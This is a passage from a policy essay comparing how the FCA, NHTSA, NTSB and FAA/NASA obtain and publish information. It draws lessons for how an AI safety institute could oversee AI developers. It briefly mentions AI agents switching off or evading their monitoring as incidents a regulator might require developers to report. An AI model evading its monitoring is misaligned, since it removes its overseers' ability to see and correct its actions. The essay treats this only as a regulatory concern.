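In February 2024 the FCA proposed to announce investigations, and sometimes name the firm, whenever this would serve the public interest. A parliamentary committee had recommended more openness in 2022 after looking into the British Steel Pension Scheme. *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (FCA, 2025) counts 133 responses to the proposal, of which 104 came from firms, trade bodies and professional advisers and 12 from consumer and non-profit groups. The FCA revised the plan to take account of the harm an announcement could do to a firm. Of the 65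 responses to the new version, 61 came from firms, their representatives and advisers.

A cross-party committee of peers also objected because it did not think the FCA had made a convincing case (UK Parliament, *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way*, 2025). On 11 March 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that the regulator was dropping the plan to name regulated firms because there was no consensus for it.

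Figures in Rathi's letter (FCA, 2025) show how little the plan would have changed. The FCA had 37 open investigations into regulated or listed firms.

| Status of the investigation | Number |
|---|---|
| Already public | 22 |
| Likely to have a public outcome by mid-2025 | 2 |
| Covert or sensitive, so the FCA would have kept it secret | 7 |
| The FCA might have announced it without naming the firm | 2 |
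| The FCA might have announced it and named the firm | 4 |

After 13 months of argument, the FCA gave up a power that it might have used against about four firms at the time. It had said it wanted broad consensus, which gave the firms it regulates something close to a veto. It was not afraid of losing information, since it could compel firms to provide it. An AI regulator could face the same pressure from developers, however strong its right to their records.

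The firms reasonably objected that publicity could ruin a firm under investigation that had done nothing wrong. Rathi wrote that no investigation into a regulated firm opened since April 2023 had closed without further action, although some of the weaker cases may still have been open. The objection applies much less to completed tests of AI models, because the institute already has a result and the developer has usually had a chance to dispute it.

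The FCA kept the parts of the plan that firms disliked least. It can now confirm an investigation that the firm or another public body has already announced, name a firm suspected of operating without authorisation, and describe the conduct it is investigating without naming anyone. Describing conduct without naming anyone resembles how AISI presents its research on human influence.

The FCA is much more open at the end of a case. When it issues a final notice, which records a penalty or other sanction, the law requires it to publish whatever information about the case it considers appropriate. It must not publish information if it thinks doing so would be unfair to the firm, harm consumers or threaten financial stability.

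FCA investigations took 42 months on average in 2023/24, though five recent ones reached a public outcome in less than 16. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 21 models in 42 months and eight in 16. Only a tiny fraction of the firms that deal with the FCA's supervisors face enforcement. If a firm quietly fixes a problem that a supervisor raised, the public may never hear about it, just as it may never hear about a fault that AISI reports privately to a developer.

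### Crash reports on automated driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided which information it would publish before companies sent it any. Since 2021 it has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and control their speed while a human driver watches the road.

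A company must report a crash within five days if a driving automation system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes involving self-driving cars go in a monthly report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

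NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids some of the weaknesses of a one-off legal demand. The agency does not need to know about a crash first, because a company's duty to report begins when it hears of one, even through an unconfirmed customer complaint or news story. The order also applies to prototypes on public roads, the closest equivalent to unreleased AI models.

NHTSA determined that, with three exceptions, nothing on the report form is confidential business information, mainly because similar crash details are already widely available from the police. Its public files name the company and the vehicle, and describe the road conditions and what the vehicle hit. The company cannot negotiate over these facts after an embarrassing crash.

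NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Under the order, information covered by a proper request stays secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. Readers might therefore learn that a car hit a motorcycle but not whether the car's software had failed to detect it. METR's readers had a similar problem with Anthropic's redactions.

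Tesla has used these exceptions heavily, and its crash narratives have been redacted in NHTSA's public files. The Washington Post sued the agency for the details of Tesla's crashes that it was withholding. In 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked.

Published crash counts can also mislead, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 40 crashes over a million miles would look worse than one with 10 crashes over 100,000 miles, even though its crash rate is less than half as high. Companies whose cars automatically send back data also learn of more crashes, so they may look more dangerous than competitors that collect less data. If AI developers had to report incidents in the same way, a company that monitored its agents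 closely could look worse than one that barely monitored them.

A similar order would suit failures of human oversight better than losses of human influence. A company can report within five days that an agent switched off its monitoring, but a user doesn't become too dependent on a chatbot at a single moment. For dependence, a regulator could instead require regular measurements, such as a quarterly count of severe cases like the one Sharma and colleagues made for Claude.

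### Accident investigations after Tesla left one

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot fine companies or make rules. It relies on manufacturers much as AISI relies on developers. When a new kind of vehicle crashes, the manufacturer's engineers often know best how to read its data, so the board invites the company to join the investigation as a "party".

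Parties help collect and interpret the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide on the probable cause. Parties need the board's approval to release information from the investigation. In many AI agreements, by contrast, the developer reviews what the evaluator wants to publish.

If cooperation fails, the board can also issue subpoenas, which are enforceable in court. It must publish a report on each accident it investigates. It protects trade secrets but may disclose them when public safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections.

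On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla published information about the driver's behaviour before the US National Transportation Safety Board had checked it. On 12 April the board announced that it had removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing investigative information. Tesla said that it had chosen to withdraw.

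The investigation continued without Tesla as a party. In February 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and towards the barrier. The driver had not reacted, probably because of distraction by a phone game and too much trust in the system. The board also found that Tesla's method of monitoring drivers' attention was ineffective, and criticised NHTSA's oversight of such systems.

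In this unwelcome finding about human oversight, the board named the company nearly two years after their public falling-out. The board could withstand the dispute because it still had its subpoena power and duty to report. AISI had neither when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request.

One case cannot show how often the board would succeed without a manufacturer's help. A fatal crash on a public highway also leaves a wrecked car, recorded data and police reports, so the board had evidence that Tesla could not withhold. An institute studying how a developer's staff use AI agents would start without such evidence and depend much more on its legal powers.

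### Confidential reports from pilots

Supporters of voluntary access to AI models can point to aviation, where people report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report errors and hazards. NASA removes identifying details from the reports before publishing them in a database, and it warns the industry about hazards.

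FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish the people who sent them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The FAA can still inspect airlines, demand records and act on evidence from other sources.

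Like AISI under the proposal for a separate regulator, NASA learns from people who trust it and has no power to punish them.

The system works partly because pilots fear FAA penalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a pilot's mistake and that the resulting suspension would cost the pilot £10,000. Protection from that penalty is worth £500 to the pilot, which may justify spending an hour on a report. If the FAA had no powers, the protection would be worth nothing, and the pilot would report only out of concern for safety.

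AISI has no penalty to waive in return for developers' candour, but a law could create one. For example, a regulator might reduce a fine for a developer that promptly told AISI about agents evading monitoring. This would give companies a reason to cooperate whatever their opinion of AISI.

The comparison between aviation and AI is limited because pilots risk their own lives when they fail to report a hazard, while a company may profit from users' dependence on its chatbot. Aviation reports also leave out names to protect individuals, so they are good for spotting patterns but poor for holding a particular company to account. Engineers at AI developers could use a confidential system to warn AISI that reviewers across the industry were approving code they did not understand, but another body would have to find out which companies were responsible.

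Both American arrangements are better evidence for cooperation backed by law than for cooperation alone. NTSB investigators work with manufacturers but can continue without them, and pilots report voluntarily to NASA under a regulator that can still punish what they conceal. Neither arrangement shows what would have happened without the legal powers, since no comparable system has operated without them. But engineers and pilots have kept cooperating for decades under these powers, which weakens the claim that such powers inevitably destroy goodwill.

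### The right to obtain information and the freedom to publish it

Each of these regulators has a legal power to obtain information or works alongside a body that does. They differ much more in what they may tell the public.

| Regulator | Power to compel | Secrecy duty | Duty to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, with fines | Protects trade secrets and investigations, with exceptions | No general duty to publish what it learns | Had sent formal requests but reported no findings by mid-October 2026 |
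| FCA | Yes, and a court can treat refusal as contempt | Covers most information about identifiable firms, unless they consent | Must publish what it considers appropriate about final notices | MPs, not the FCA, published the full RBS report |
| NHTSA, for automated driving | Yes, with daily penalties | Covers personal details and up to three items that companies ask to protect | Has said it will publish the rest | Publishes crashes by company, sometimes without the explanation |
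| NTSB | Yes, by subpoena | Protects trade secrets, unless safety requires disclosure | Must report on each accident it investigates | Criticised Tesla by name after removing it as a party |
| FAA, with NASA's reporting system | The FAA can compel, but NASA relies on volunteers | Protects the identity of people who report | None for individual reports, though NASA publishes many | Publishes hazards without naming those involved |

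The FCA and the NTSB can both force a company to hand over evidence. The FCA's staff could commit a crime by publishing it without consent, while the NTSB has to publish its conclusions. Legislators decided separately whether each agency could demand evidence and what it could or must publish, and a law on AI would have to cover both.

If Parliament gave a regulator access to developers' records and copied the FCA's secrecy rule, officials could learn that a company had knowingly made its chatbot more addictive and be unable to tell the public. Parliament could instead follow NHTSA and list in advance what the regulator would publish: the company, the product, the kind of harm, the size of the effect and whether the company had acted. Developers could still ask to protect their training methods. In the invented chatbot example, the public would then learn that a training choice had raised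 users' requests for decisions by 40%, a finding the company could redact under its contract with the evaluator.
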